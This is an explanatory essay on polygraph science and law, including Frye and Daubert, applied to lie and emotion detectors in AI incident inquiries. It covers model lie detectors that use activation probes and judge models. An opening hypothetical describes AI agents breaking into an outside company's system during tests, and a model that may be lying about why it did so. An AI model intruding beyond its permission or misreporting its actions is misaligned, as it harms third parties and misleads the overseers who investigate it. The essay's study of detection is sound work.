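# Polygraph law as a precedent for lie and emotion detectors in AI incident investigations

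## Polygraphs, emotion detectors and lie detectors for AI models

A lie detector is a procedure for inferring from a measurable signal whether a speaker is being deceptive. The best known is the polygraph test, in which an examiner infers deception from recordings of a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. Ross (2022), in *To Tell the Truth*, a short history for the Law Library of Congress, recounts how a US appeals court rejected the test as evidence in 1923 and how Congress prohibited most private employers from requiring it in 1988. Police forces and security agencies continued to use it. Engineers have since built software meant to detect deception or emotion from a person's voice, face, eyes or writing, and AI researchers have built separate tools meant to detect lying by AI models.

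Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into an outside company's computer system. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had done this during security tests. In this hypothetical case, an engineer says nobody knew the test environment had an internet connection, and the user who set the task denies asking for an intrusion. The model, when questioned, replies that it thought the target was a simulation. May the investigators rely on a machine's finding that the engineer, the user or the model was lying?

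In an incident inquiry of this kind, a company, regulator, outside evaluator or court can therefore test staff, users and models. Investigators can measure different things in each. A staff member can sit in a room wearing sensors. A user may be a stranger in another country who has left only a text log and perhaps a recorded call. A model has no body to measure, but an investigator with enough access can record the numbers its network computes and ask it the same question a thousand times.

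### How a polygraph examination runs

Most of the examination is conversation. In the comparison question test, the most common format worldwide, the examiner begins with a pretest interview that lasts half an hour to two hours, sometimes longer. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the National Research Council for the US Department of Energy, describes an interview that covers the procedure, the examinee's medical history and the questions to come. The examiner also tries to convince the examinee that the instrument will catch any lie. One way is a demonstration in which the examinee picks a card or a number and denies each possibility in turn while wearing the sensors. The examiner then says which denial was false. According to the National Research Council, these demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the examinee.

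The examiner then asks yes-or-no questions. A relevant question is about the incident, such as "Did you know before the test began that the machine could reach the internet?" A comparison question is about a broader misdeed that would worry almost anyone, such as "Have you ever broken a company security rule?" In the probable-lie version, the examiner steers the examinee towards answering no, assuming that the answer is false or at least uncomfortable. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the examinee to lie by answering no. The examiner also asks neutral questions in between, such as "Is today Monday?"

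While the examinee answers, the polygraph records respiration, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. To score this record, called the chart, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reactions to comparison questions. In one common system, the examiner rates each physiological measure on a seven-point scale for each relevant question. A stronger reaction to the relevant questions counts towards deception and a stronger reaction to the comparison questions counts towards truthfulness, but some charts are inconclusive.

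The inference assumes that an honest person will worry more about the comparison question and a liar more about the relevant one. But an honest engineer who fears dismissal might well react most to the question about the incident. According to the National Research Council, even practitioners do not claim that the instrument measures deception directly. In *The Polygraph*, a debate published by the British security research centre CREST, the psychologist Aldert Vrij objected that the test has no solid theory behind it. He also argued that an examiner who expects guilt tends to stress the relevant questions, which makes a failed test more likely. The psychiatrist Don Grubin, who led the introduction of polygraph testing for British sex offenders, replied that the physiological responses reflect mental effort and the personal importance of what the examinee remembers, though he too rejects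 the name "lie detector".

An examination also produces both a reading, which is the detector's result for this person, and whatever the person discloses along the way. The two are easy to confuse. People often disclose things after the examiner says that one question seems to be causing trouble, but some confess before the examiner has recorded anything. An admission can be true and valuable without being evidence that the chart can tell lies from truth.

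### Testing for recognition

The concealed information test uses the same sensors, but to detect whether someone recognizes a detail that only the culprit, a witness or the investigators could know. Suppose the intruding agent copied a particular file, and an engineer denies having watched the session. The examiner presents five file names, one of them correct. None of the five should stand out to someone who did not see the session.

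Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka (2019), in *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, describe how examiners run the test in Japan, where it is the only polygraph method that criminal investigators use. The examiner first asks what the examinee already knows and drops any question the examinee admits being able to answer. After a practice round with playing cards, the examiner shows all the items in advance, asks whether any have personal significance, and replaces those that do, since a person who bought a watch last week may react to "watch". The examiner then presents the items 20 to 30 seconds apart and repeats the set three to five times in changing order. An examinee who recognizes an item typically sweats more, breathes less deeply, and has a slower heartbeat and a smaller pulse. A full session covers four to seven such questions.

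The concealed information test protects innocent people partly because they are unlikely to react most to the correct item by chance. With six items per question, someone who knows nothing has a one-in-six chance of doing so on one question and a one-in-36 chance of doing so on two independent questions. In a pooled analysis of laboratory studies that Matsuda and colleagues cite, the test wrongly flagged 4.1% of people who lacked the knowledge and missed 19.4% of those who had it. Vrij, a critic of the comparison question test, calls the concealed information test one of the best lie detection methods ever invented.

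Examiners can also use the test to find out something they don't know. If a woman is missing, for example, they can name several cities and watch for a reaction to one of them. An incident inquiry could do the same with places where someone might have stored deleted logs. But the test needs details that innocent people don't know, and these are hard to keep secret after an AI incident. In the Japanese cases that Matsuda and colleagues reviewed, lawyers often asked whether the defendant could have learned the detail from interrogation or rumour, or simply guessed it. After a breach, security staff and managers at two companies may read the same logs within hours, and all of them would then recognise the file name. An investigator who wanted to use the test would have to withhold some details almost at once.

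### Automated detectors used on people

The newer tools replace some or all of the examiner's work with software. Voice stress programs measure changes in the pitch and fine tremor of speech. Face software detects muscle movements and assigns emotion labels to combinations of them, such as "sadness" for raised inner brows, lowered brows and downturned lip corners. Eye trackers record where a person looks and for how long, and how often they blink. Text classifiers convert a statement into numbers, such as word frequencies, and compare these with the numbers for statements that researchers have labelled true or false. Remote photoplethysmography estimates the pulse from ordinary video by tracking faint changes in skin colour as blood circulates. Each of these measurements can change for reasons unrelated to lying.

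Voice analysis shows most clearly the gap between detecting stress and detecting lies. Of 19 studies in the review *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech*, 15 found that average pitch rose under stress. Yet in *Speech timing cues reveal deceptive speech in social deduction board games*, lying had no measurable effect on pitch, though lies were twice as likely as true statements to contain silent pauses. Lying in a board game is relaxed, so the result may not carry over to an interview with one's job at stake. Still, it suggests that pitch follows stress, which honest suspects also feel. Outsiders also can't check how some products reach their results. *Is organizational intervention using Layered Voice Analysis effective*, a trial in call centres, notes that the formula behind one voice program, which some police agencies use to look for deceptive intent,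 is a trade secret.

Software that infers feelings from the face or voice is one kind of emotion recognition system. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, defines such a system as one that identifies or infers the "emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. A program that infers an intention to deceive from someone's face could plausibly fit that definition. One that classifies typed statements probably would not, and a detector for AI models does not. The Act's *Recital 44* cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of inferring emotions, partly because people express them so differently. One version of FaceReader, a widely used research tool, detects only 20 of the 46 facial movements in the standard catalogue, according to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection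 of emotion–behavior relationships*.

Reported accuracy varies widely, and some of the figures come from very small studies. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes a detector for remote job interviews that scored highly in a study with four participants. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, ran an open competition to detect lies from video and sound, testing systems on recordings unlike their training data. The best team classified 71% of clips correctly and the next two about 57%. One of the training datasets came from real trials, and its compilers had labelled clips as deceptive or truthful according to the outcome of the case. Software trained on those labels learns partly to imitate juries, which is a drawback in a tool that a court might use to check testimony.

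There is much more evidence on detecting lies in text. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 3,653 classifiers in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and found a pooled accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Large language models did not improve accuracy. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

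### Detectors used on models

A model lie detector is any method that estimates whether an AI model's statement contradicts what the model internally represents as true. A false statement is therefore not necessarily a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model trained by its developers to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. The training may instead have changed its belief, or produced a reflex with no belief behind it. Investigators can assume that a human engineer has a belief about the matter in question, but they must first establish that a model has one.

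The four detectors that Cooney and colleagues compared use different material:

- A judge, which is a second AI model, reads the transcript together with the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and grades its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10.
- A probe, a small classifier trained on examples of honesty and deception, takes as its input the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text.
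- Another probe works on the activations at the moment when the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- The last detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect statement and looks for a telltale pattern in the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

The two methods with follow-up questions resemble a polygraph examination only in procedure. The model has no arousal to record and no fear of detection to build up beforehand. The classifier detects whatever pattern separated lies from honest answers in its training examples, and if those examples were mislabelled, it has learned the wrong pattern.

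The access a developer grants determines which of these methods an investigator can use. In the lie-detection experiment of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the auditor with the least access sees only the query and the reply, while higher levels of access add activations from inside the network. An outside company that has suffered a break-in will usually have the lowest level of access, and the developer, which may have the most to lose from the inquiry, will have the highest.

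### Four uses of a reading

Investigators might give a detector test, use the reading to guide the inquiry, base a decision on it, or offer it as evidence at trial. The law has different rules for each of these, so permission to do one does not include permission to do the next.

Giving the test may itself be unlawful, regardless of how the result is used. A private American company that requires an engineer to take a polygraph is subject to the 1988 Act, while a government employer is exempt. Investigative use means using a reading to decide where to look next, such as whose messages to search first, without offering it as proof. This has been the polygraph's most established use. Japanese police examiners handle about 5,000 cases a year, and the results come up in court in only a few of them. Ross records that the US Defense Department has allowed its investigators to use the test to supplement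 other forms of investigation but never to replace them.

Basing a decision on the reading goes further, because somebody bears the consequence when the company dismisses the engineer, closes the user's account or withdraws the model from service. The FBI requires every job applicant to pass a polygraph. British authorities use the test to supervise some released offenders. Grubin favours that practice but does not think the results belong in court. Finally, admissibility is whether a court will let the judge or jury deciding the facts consider the reading. The rules range from a flat ban in American courts-martial to acceptance in Poland and Japan.

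### How to count a detector's errors

For any of these uses, an investigator needs to know how often the detector is wrong, and a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Suppose a detector classifies 200 statements, 20 of which are lies.

| | Flagged as a lie | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest statements | 18 | 162 | 180 |

Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 18 out of 180, or 10%. Specificity is the share of honest statements that it clears, here 162 out of 180, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 85%.

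Plain accuracy, the share of all 200 statements that the detector classifies correctly, is 89%. A detector that cleared every statement without examining it would score 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss. Similarly, the second-placed team in the video competition had 57.6% accuracy but scored under 8 out of 100 on a measure that depends on catching the deceptive clips, so by the organisers' definitions its system caught hardly any of them.

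The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes a study in which researchers asked 319 people in an Oklahoma jail about recent drug use, ran two voice programs on the answers and checked the answers against urine tests. The programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the honest answers, a balanced accuracy of about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Only 14% of these arrestees lied, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the software. The two groups were different people and the earlier interview was longer, so the software may not explain the whole gap, but a device that barely works can apparently still make people more truthful if they believe it works.

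A detector's reported accuracy also depends on two choices. The first is the threshold, since most detectors produce a score and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a lie. A lower threshold catches more liars but also accuses more honest people. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the probes would flag 1% of a model's ordinary replies. The second choice is how to count inconclusive results. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) used both methods in a concealed information test of 39 volunteers, about half of whom had carried out a mock theft of exam questions. Eye tracking classified 94.9% of them correctly and the polygraph 88.2%, but the polygraph figure excludes five people on whom the examiner could reach no conclusion. Counting those five as failures lowers it to 77%.

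## Working out how much a person's test result proves

If the engineer in the hypothetical break-in fails a polygraph test, the probability that the engineer lied depends on how much more often liars fail than honest people do, and on how strong the case against the engineer was beforehand. The National Research Council's 2003 review remains the standard source on how often each group fails, though defenders and critics of the test still argue about what the review's figures mean.

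### The 2003 review

The National Research Council used only studies that met a minimum standard, which included describing the choice of questions and the physiological measures well enough for someone else to repeat the test. Fifty-seven studies met it. Fifty were laboratory studies, with a total of 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. In a typical laboratory study, some participants committed a mock crime and then lied about it. The other seven studies covered 582 tests from the case files of police forces and polygraph examiners.

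The National Research Council calculated an accuracy index for each study so that it could compare studies that had used different thresholds. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more deceptive-looking score than a randomly chosen honest person, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The median was 0.86 for laboratory studies and 0.89 for field studies, and the middle half of all results lay between 0.81 and 0.91.

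The Council warned that the index is not a percentage of correct results. In its worked example, a test with an index of 0.90 has to fail 16% of honest people to catch 80% of liars. People often repeat the index figures as "80 to 90% accurate", and Grubin and Vrij, who agree on little else, both did so in the CREST debate.

Results also varied between studies. Where examiners used a cut-off that failed about 10% of honest people, they caught between 43% and 100% of the liars. The Council found no explanation for this variation in sample size, study quality, funding or publication date. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference could have been due to chance.

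The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who have not learned to beat them. It believed that accuracy is lower in real investigations than in the studies, but could not say by how much. It reasoned partly from medicine, where a new diagnostic test rarely does as well in ordinary clinics as in its first trials. Those trials use clear-cut cases and expert staff, as did most of the polygraph studies.

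### Testing people when there is no known incident

The evidence on screening was much weaker. An examiner who screens a workforce has no particular event to ask about, so the questions are broad: "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An honest employee may react because the question reminds them of a trivial lapse. The question is also similar to the comparison questions, so the two sets of reactions are harder to tell apart. Only one study used real screening data, from 769 tests on applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its index was 0.81, but the National Research Council judged its methods too poor to include it in the 57 studies. In several simulated screening studies, examiners could tell who had lied but not which answers were lies, so an examiner who follows up on the "suspicious" question may be asking about the wrong thing.

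It can be hard to tell whether a screening result was correct. The National Research Council reports that 85 of the first 2,000 employees tested at the US Department of Energy had suspicious charts. All 85 admitted some minor infraction, and the examiners then cleared them. Some of the programme's staff took this as proof of high accuracy, but if the purpose was to find spies, all 85 results were false alarms. If nearly everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule, as officials told the Council, the examiners might also have got similar admissions from people who had passed.

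Grubin and Vrij had the same disagreement two decades later. Grubin put the accuracy of screening tests nearer 80% than 90%, and noted that about two-thirds of the sex offenders who fail in the British programme then disclose something that explains the failure. Vrij replied that no peer-reviewed study supports the 80% figure, and that a person who fails has good reason to offer the examiner some small admission, true or not. Such disclosures can't establish the error rate, because people who pass aren't pressed in the same way.

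Screening would have another problem even if the test were as good as the best studies suggest. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought real screening could achieve.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies as a share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
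| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

With the stricter cut-off, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The Council called the choice between the two cut-offs unacceptable. It advised agencies that screen anyway to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

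The same reasoning works for any detector and any group. Suppose investigators test N people, a share p of whom are lying. The test flags a share s of the liars (its sensitivity) and a share f of the honest people (its false positive rate). It will then flag N × p × s liars and N × (1 − p) × f honest people. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged person is lying:

odds after the test = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [s ÷ f]

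The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often liars fail than honest people do. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. Dividing the odds by one plus themselves gives a probability, so odds of 5 to 1 become 5/6, or 83%. For someone who passes, the likelihood ratio is (1 − s) ÷ (1 − f), which is below one for any test that works, so it lowers the odds.

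At the Council's first threshold, 80% of liars and 16% of honest people fail the test, so a liar is five times as likely to fail as an honest person (a likelihood ratio of 5). The AI company might use that test in two different situations.

In one investigation, the only suspect is an engineer. Access logs, messages and a colleague's account leave it about equally likely that the engineer did or did not know about the internet connection. In the other, investigators have no suspect but believe that five of the company's 5,000 employees knew, so they test everyone.

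| | One suspect | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 50% | 0.1% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 1 | 1 to 999 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failed test | 5 | 5 |
| Posterior odds after failing | 5 to 1 | 5 to 999 |
| Probability after failing | 83% | 0.5% |
| Probability after passing | 19% | 0.02% |

In the company-wide test, four of the five people who knew fail, but so do about 800 who did not, so any one employee who fails is almost certainly honest. The single suspect who fails is probably lying, but about one in six such suspects would be honest, which is a lot if the engineer's job is at stake. A failed test would raise the probability that the suspect is lying to 95% only if the other evidence already put it at 79%.

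The rule is easy to misapply. The prior has to come from evidence other than the test, and each piece of evidence should count only once. If the examiner has read the incident file and suspects the engineer, the bias that Vrij described can make a failed result more likely. An investigator who then weighs that result together with the file is counting some of the file's evidence twice.

An investigator also can't simply repeat the test and multiply by five again. That would be valid if the errors were independent, but an honest person who fails out of fear of losing a job will probably be just as afraid the next day. Doctors can follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up.

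Testing a whole team also raises the risk of a false positive. If five honest engineers each have a 16% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 58%. An investigator who tests people one after another until somebody fails will often label someone a liar even when the whole team is honest.

### Does the ratio hold in real cases?

The likelihood ratio of about five in the Council's example is close to the ratio from a later meta-analysis. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, pooled 138 sets of results with 11,053 decisions, and 43% of those sets were too recent for the Council to have seen. The pooled sensitivity was 87.9% and the pooled specificity 84.3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.6. Honts, Thurber and Handler caution against relying on those two averages because the studies used different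 cut-offs, but the averages are close to the Council's numbers. Charles Honts, a psychologist at Boise State University, has studied the test since 1980 and is its leading academic defender. Defenders and critics mostly argue over whether such results hold for a frightened suspect in a real investigation.

William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota and a long-standing critic of the polygraph, thinks laboratory results do not carry over to real cases. In *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (2001), he argued that an honest volunteer in a mock crime loses nothing by failing. The question about the staged theft hardly matters to the volunteer, while the prying comparison questions may well be upsetting, so the volunteer reacts more strongly to the comparison questions and passes. An honest suspect in a real case knows which question matters, and may react more strongly to that one and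 fail. If Iacono is right, laboratory studies understate the false positive rate, which is the error rate that should matter most to an accused person.

Honts and colleagues tested this by comparing studies with different stakes. Their main measure was a correlation between the truth and the test result that penalizes inconclusive results less than errors. The correlation was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. They interpret this to mean that the test works better when the stakes are real, and that experiments underestimate its accuracy.

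Their own data only weakly support that explanation. Nearly all the studies with real stakes were also field studies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from everything else that differs in the field. Within the experiments alone, the correlation was 0.66 when researchers offered volunteers a reward for passing and 0.61 when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Something other than motivation may be raising the field results, and the critics have suggested what it could be.

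### Cases confirmed by confession

To measure accuracy in the field, researchers must know who was lying, and they usually rely on confessions. But police often obtain the confession by confronting a suspect who has just failed the test. If an innocent person fails, no confession follows, and if a guilty person passes, the examiner doesn't press for one. The study therefore leaves out both kinds of error.

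Iacono illustrated this in 1991 with a thought experiment about 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph no better than a coin toss. Examiners test the guilty suspect first in half the cases and stop as soon as someone fails. One in five of the guilty people who fail then confesses, and nobody else does.

- Where the guilty suspect goes first (400 cases), 200 fail and 40 of them confess.
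- Where the innocent suspect goes first (400 cases), 200 pass, so the examiner goes on to test the guilty suspect. Of those 200 guilty suspects, 100 fail and 20 confess.

A researcher who collects only the cases with confessions will have 60 guilty people who all failed and 20 innocent people who all passed, so the coin toss will look 100% accurate.

Honts and Thurber challenged these assumptions in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They wrote that few real cases have exactly two suspects, that police have other evidence, and that guilty people also confess for reasons unrelated to a polygraph. They knew of no study in which the comparison question test had performed at chance. The 2021 meta-analysis adds two field studies that tested people in pairs and determined who was guilty without relying on confessions. These had correlations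 of 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than the average for field studies. Iacono and the Israeli psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar dispute that method as well.

The closest thing to a direct test is a study by Iacono and a colleague with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. They took cases in which nobody confessed after the polygraph but someone confessed later, once the police had found more evidence. The test had correctly cleared only 57% of the innocent suspects. They could not calculate the test's accuracy for guilty suspects, because the police usually stopped looking for evidence once someone had failed. If the other 43% of innocent suspects all failed, even a test that caught every liar would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.3. For the engineer with even odds, failing would then raise the probability of lying to 70%, not 83%.

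This is one study, by a critic, and dozens of others point the other way. But nearly all of those share the same weakness, and Honts and colleagues themselves call the uniformity of the field research disturbing. The thought experiment proves that a useless test could score highly in a confession-based study, but it doesn't prove that the polygraph is useless. Nobody has measured how large the bias is in practice. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar concluded in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) that the test does better than chance and that its error rate is unknown, which was also roughly the Council's view. An investigator would be wise to do the calculation with both 2 and 5 and see whether the decision changes.

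### Countermeasures, scoring rules and private tests

An examinee who knows how the comparison question test works can try to beat it by producing a stronger reaction to the comparison questions, for instance by doing mental arithmetic or lightly biting the tongue. Much of the evidence that this works comes from Honts's own laboratory. According to Iacono's summary of those experiments, half or more of the guilty volunteers beat the test after less than 30 minutes of instruction, and examiners could not see that they were doing anything. The National Research Council wanted other laboratories to confirm the finding. It also said that mock crimes are a poor guide here too, because suspects and examiners both try harder in real cases.

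How often people try countermeasures in real cases is uncertain. Grubin estimates that about 5% of tested sex offenders in Britain appear to try them, and that the figure is much higher among terrorist offenders. A security engineer at an AI company could easily find the instructions. Suppose that half the liars who would have failed now pass, so that sensitivity drops from 80% to 40% and the likelihood ratio of a failed test falls from 5 to 2.5. A pass loses even more of its value. If the engineer started with a 50% probability of lying, a pass now lowers it only to 42%, where before it would have lowered it to 19%. So investigators should be most careful about clearing someone because they passed. Honest people also have a reason to avoid countermeasures, since some studies found that innocent volunteers who tried them became more likely to fail.

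The agency's scoring rules can matter as much as the examinee's behaviour. In a middle-of-the-range sample of studies, Honts and colleagues found that 18.3% of innocent people and 10% of guilty people got an inconclusive result, so an inconclusive chart is weak evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.55. According to court testimony they cite, the FBI treats such charts as signs of deception because it cares far more about missing a liar than about accusing an honest person. Honts, the polygraph's chief academic defender, calculates from government data that only 17% of innocent people would get through an FBI test without an interrogation. If so, 83% of innocent people fail, and the likelihood ratio of failing is at most 1.2. Anyone who receives a "failed" result needs to know which cut-off the examiner used and how inconclusive charts were counted.

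Passed tests can also mislead. When a defence lawyer arranges a test in private, Iacono calls it "friendly", because the lawyer discloses the result only if the client passes. The client has less to fear, and a guilty client can try again. If a test detects 80% of liars, a liar has a 20% chance of passing a single test but a 49% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. A company that offers a regulator its employees' passed polygraphs should therefore have to say how many tests it commissioned.

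Any likelihood ratio is also an average over the people researchers tested. The National Research Council cited evidence that honest people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Almost nobody had tested this on the polygraph itself. In one unpublished set of examinations from a government training school, honest Black examinees failed significantly more often than honest white ones, but a later, smaller set showed no difference. Grubin acknowledged that there is no specific research on people with autism, ADHD or post-traumatic stress, and said that examiners need to be more careful with them.

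### Automated detectors

Readers can also use the likelihood ratio to compare the polygraph with newer tools, including some from 2026. Where a study gives only overall accuracy, the table is based on the assumption that the detector is wrong equally often about liars and honest people.

| Method | Lies flagged | Honest people or statements flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
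| Polygraph, pooled by Honts and colleagues | 87.9% | 15.7% | 5.6 |
| Polygraph, example of the National Research Council | 80% | 16% | 5.0 |
| Text classifiers, pooled by Loconte and colleagues | 74.4% (assumed) | 25.6% (assumed) | 2.9 |
| Best video system in the contest run by Zhu and colleagues | 71% (assumed) | 29% (assumed) | 2.4 |
| Voice stress programs in the Oklahoma jail | 15% | 8.5% | 1.8 |
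| People judging without any tool | 54% (assumed) | 46% (assumed) | 1.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The polygraph figures come mostly from people similar to those researchers used to develop the method, while the video contest organizers deliberately chose recordings unlike the training data. This makes the contest a harder and more realistic test, because a developer investigating an unknown user's recorded call would also be working with a recording unlike the training data. The next two teams would have a ratio of only about 1.3, and the equal-errors assumption does not hold for the runner-up.

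The text average is probably a fair guide to how well such software does on the kind of statements researchers collect. But researchers could seldom fully verify those statements, so text research has its own version of the confession problem. For the engineer with even odds, a ratio of 2.9 means that a flagged statement would raise the probability of a lie from 50% to 74%. If the same classifier screened the chat logs of a million users, 1,000 of whom had lied about what they were doing, it would flag 744 of the liars and about 256,000 honest users.

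The eye-tracking result of Celniak and colleagues looks far better. An accuracy of 94.9% would imply a ratio of almost 19. But the study had only 39 volunteers, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%, and the ratio anywhere from about 5 to 70. The Centre for Forensic Neuroscience, which has an interest in the matter because it sells polygraph examinations, fairly pointed out that the eye-tracking and polygraph tests differed in the number of items, the repetitions, the presentation and the scoring, so the study can't show that eyes are a better signal than sweat. Nobody has yet shown that the eye-tracking method works in real investigations.

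The bottom row of the table is the benchmark that Honts and colleagues use. They found that a comparison question test gives an investigator several times more information than an untrained person's impression of whether someone is lying. That is true, but the benchmark is low. An investigator of an AI incident also has logs, code histories and other witnesses, and needs to know what a test adds to those. The National Research Council found essentially no evidence on that question.

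### Reading emotion from a face

Emotion recognition software reports a feeling, such as fear, and leaves the investigator to infer whether the person is lying. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has made the best-known case against reading feelings from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence that faces reveal six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a face to reveal anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry and seldom otherwise. The review found that angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but on average less than 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. The link between feeling and expression varies between cultures, between situations, and between people in the same situation.

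The main reply was that six emotions and a handful of stereotyped faces are too crude a test. Cowen, Sauter and colleagues argued in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that people reliably distinguish dozens of emotions when they can draw on face, voice and body together. For *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used software to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to occur in particular settings, such as weddings or sports, and that 12 regions of the world shared about 70% of that pattern. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but an investigator can't use it to work out what one person felt at one moment, because the software had no access to what the people in the videos were feeling.

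Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) addressed that narrower question in *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, a meta-analysis of studies that recorded people's emotions and their faces. The complete predicted expression appeared in about 13% of cases, and a complete or partial one in 23%. This later evidence favours Barrett on the point that matters for an interview.

Even if software recognized emotions perfectly, an investigator would still have to infer from the emotion whether the person lied. The National Research Council described the theory behind the polygraph as a chain in which lying causes psychological arousal, arousal causes bodily changes, and the instrument records them. The test is only as valid as those links. Emotion software relies on a similar chain, in which lying causes an emotion and the emotion shows on the face. The investigator must infer the emotion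 from the face, and then the lie from the emotion.

A calculation with invented but generous numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that software detects fear in 80% of frightened people and wrongly reports it in 10% of calm ones. Its likelihood ratio is 8, which is excellent for a fear detector. Suppose also that 60% of lying employees are frightened in an interview about a serious incident, and so are 40% of honest ones, who could also lose their jobs.

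- Among liars, the software reports fear in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%.
- Among honest employees, it reports fear in 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%.

The likelihood ratio for lying is 52 ÷ 38, or about 1.4. If the probability that an engineer was lying was 50% before the interview, the result would raise it to 58%. Even software that never made a mistake about fear would raise the ratio only to 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, because so many honest people are frightened too.

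## How courts have ruled on polygraph results, and why

Most American courts exclude polygraph results, although they normally admit evidence that makes a disputed fact more or less probable, and a polygraph result with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5 does make a lie more probable. Some of their reasons depend on the error rate and would weaken with a better detector, but others would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. If the engineer's result came up in a lawsuit over the break-in and the judge excluded it, the judge's reason would show whether a more accurate test could ever be admitted.

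### The blood pressure test in Frye

In the early 1920s, James Frye confessed to a murder in Washington, D.C., giving police correct details of the killing. He withdrew the confession a few days later, saying he had made it in return for a promised share of the reward for his own conviction. The psychologist William Marston tested Frye in jail with a forerunner of the polygraph that measured only systolic blood pressure, and concluded that his claim of innocence was entirely truthful. The National Research Council takes this account from Marston's own later book, so it is not neutral.

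The trial judge refused to let Marston testify and rejected an offer to repeat the test in front of the jury. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder. On appeal, Frye's lawyers argued that telling the truth takes no effort, but lying does, and that this effort raises blood pressure. They said an honest but nervous person's blood pressure is highest at the start and then falls, while a liar's rises as the questions approach the lie.

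The appeal court was not persuaded. Van Orsdel wrote in *Frye v. The United States* (1923) that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert can base testimony on it. The blood pressure test did not yet have that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. The court considered only whether the relevant scientists accepted the test, not how often it was wrong.

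The opinion is 669 words long, according to *On Evidence*, a history of the case in the *Yale Law Journal*. Its general acceptance test was the dominant standard for seven decades, and several states still use it. For much of that time, though, judges invoked it selectively. They applied it consistently only to polygraph evidence, according to a law review article that a federal appeals court cited in 1989 when it reconsidered whether polygraph results could be admitted.

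### Daubert and the wider reliability test

The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts in 1993. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* was a dispute about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court held that Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, does not require general acceptance. Instead, the trial judge acts as a gatekeeper and decides whether the expert's method is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. The Court suggested five things to consider:

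- whether anyone can test the technique, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

General acceptance became one consideration among several. In 1999 the Court held that judges must check the reliability of testimony from technical and other specialised experts as well as scientists. The next year rule-makers wrote the reliability test into Rule 702, which now requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment clarified that the party offering the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met.

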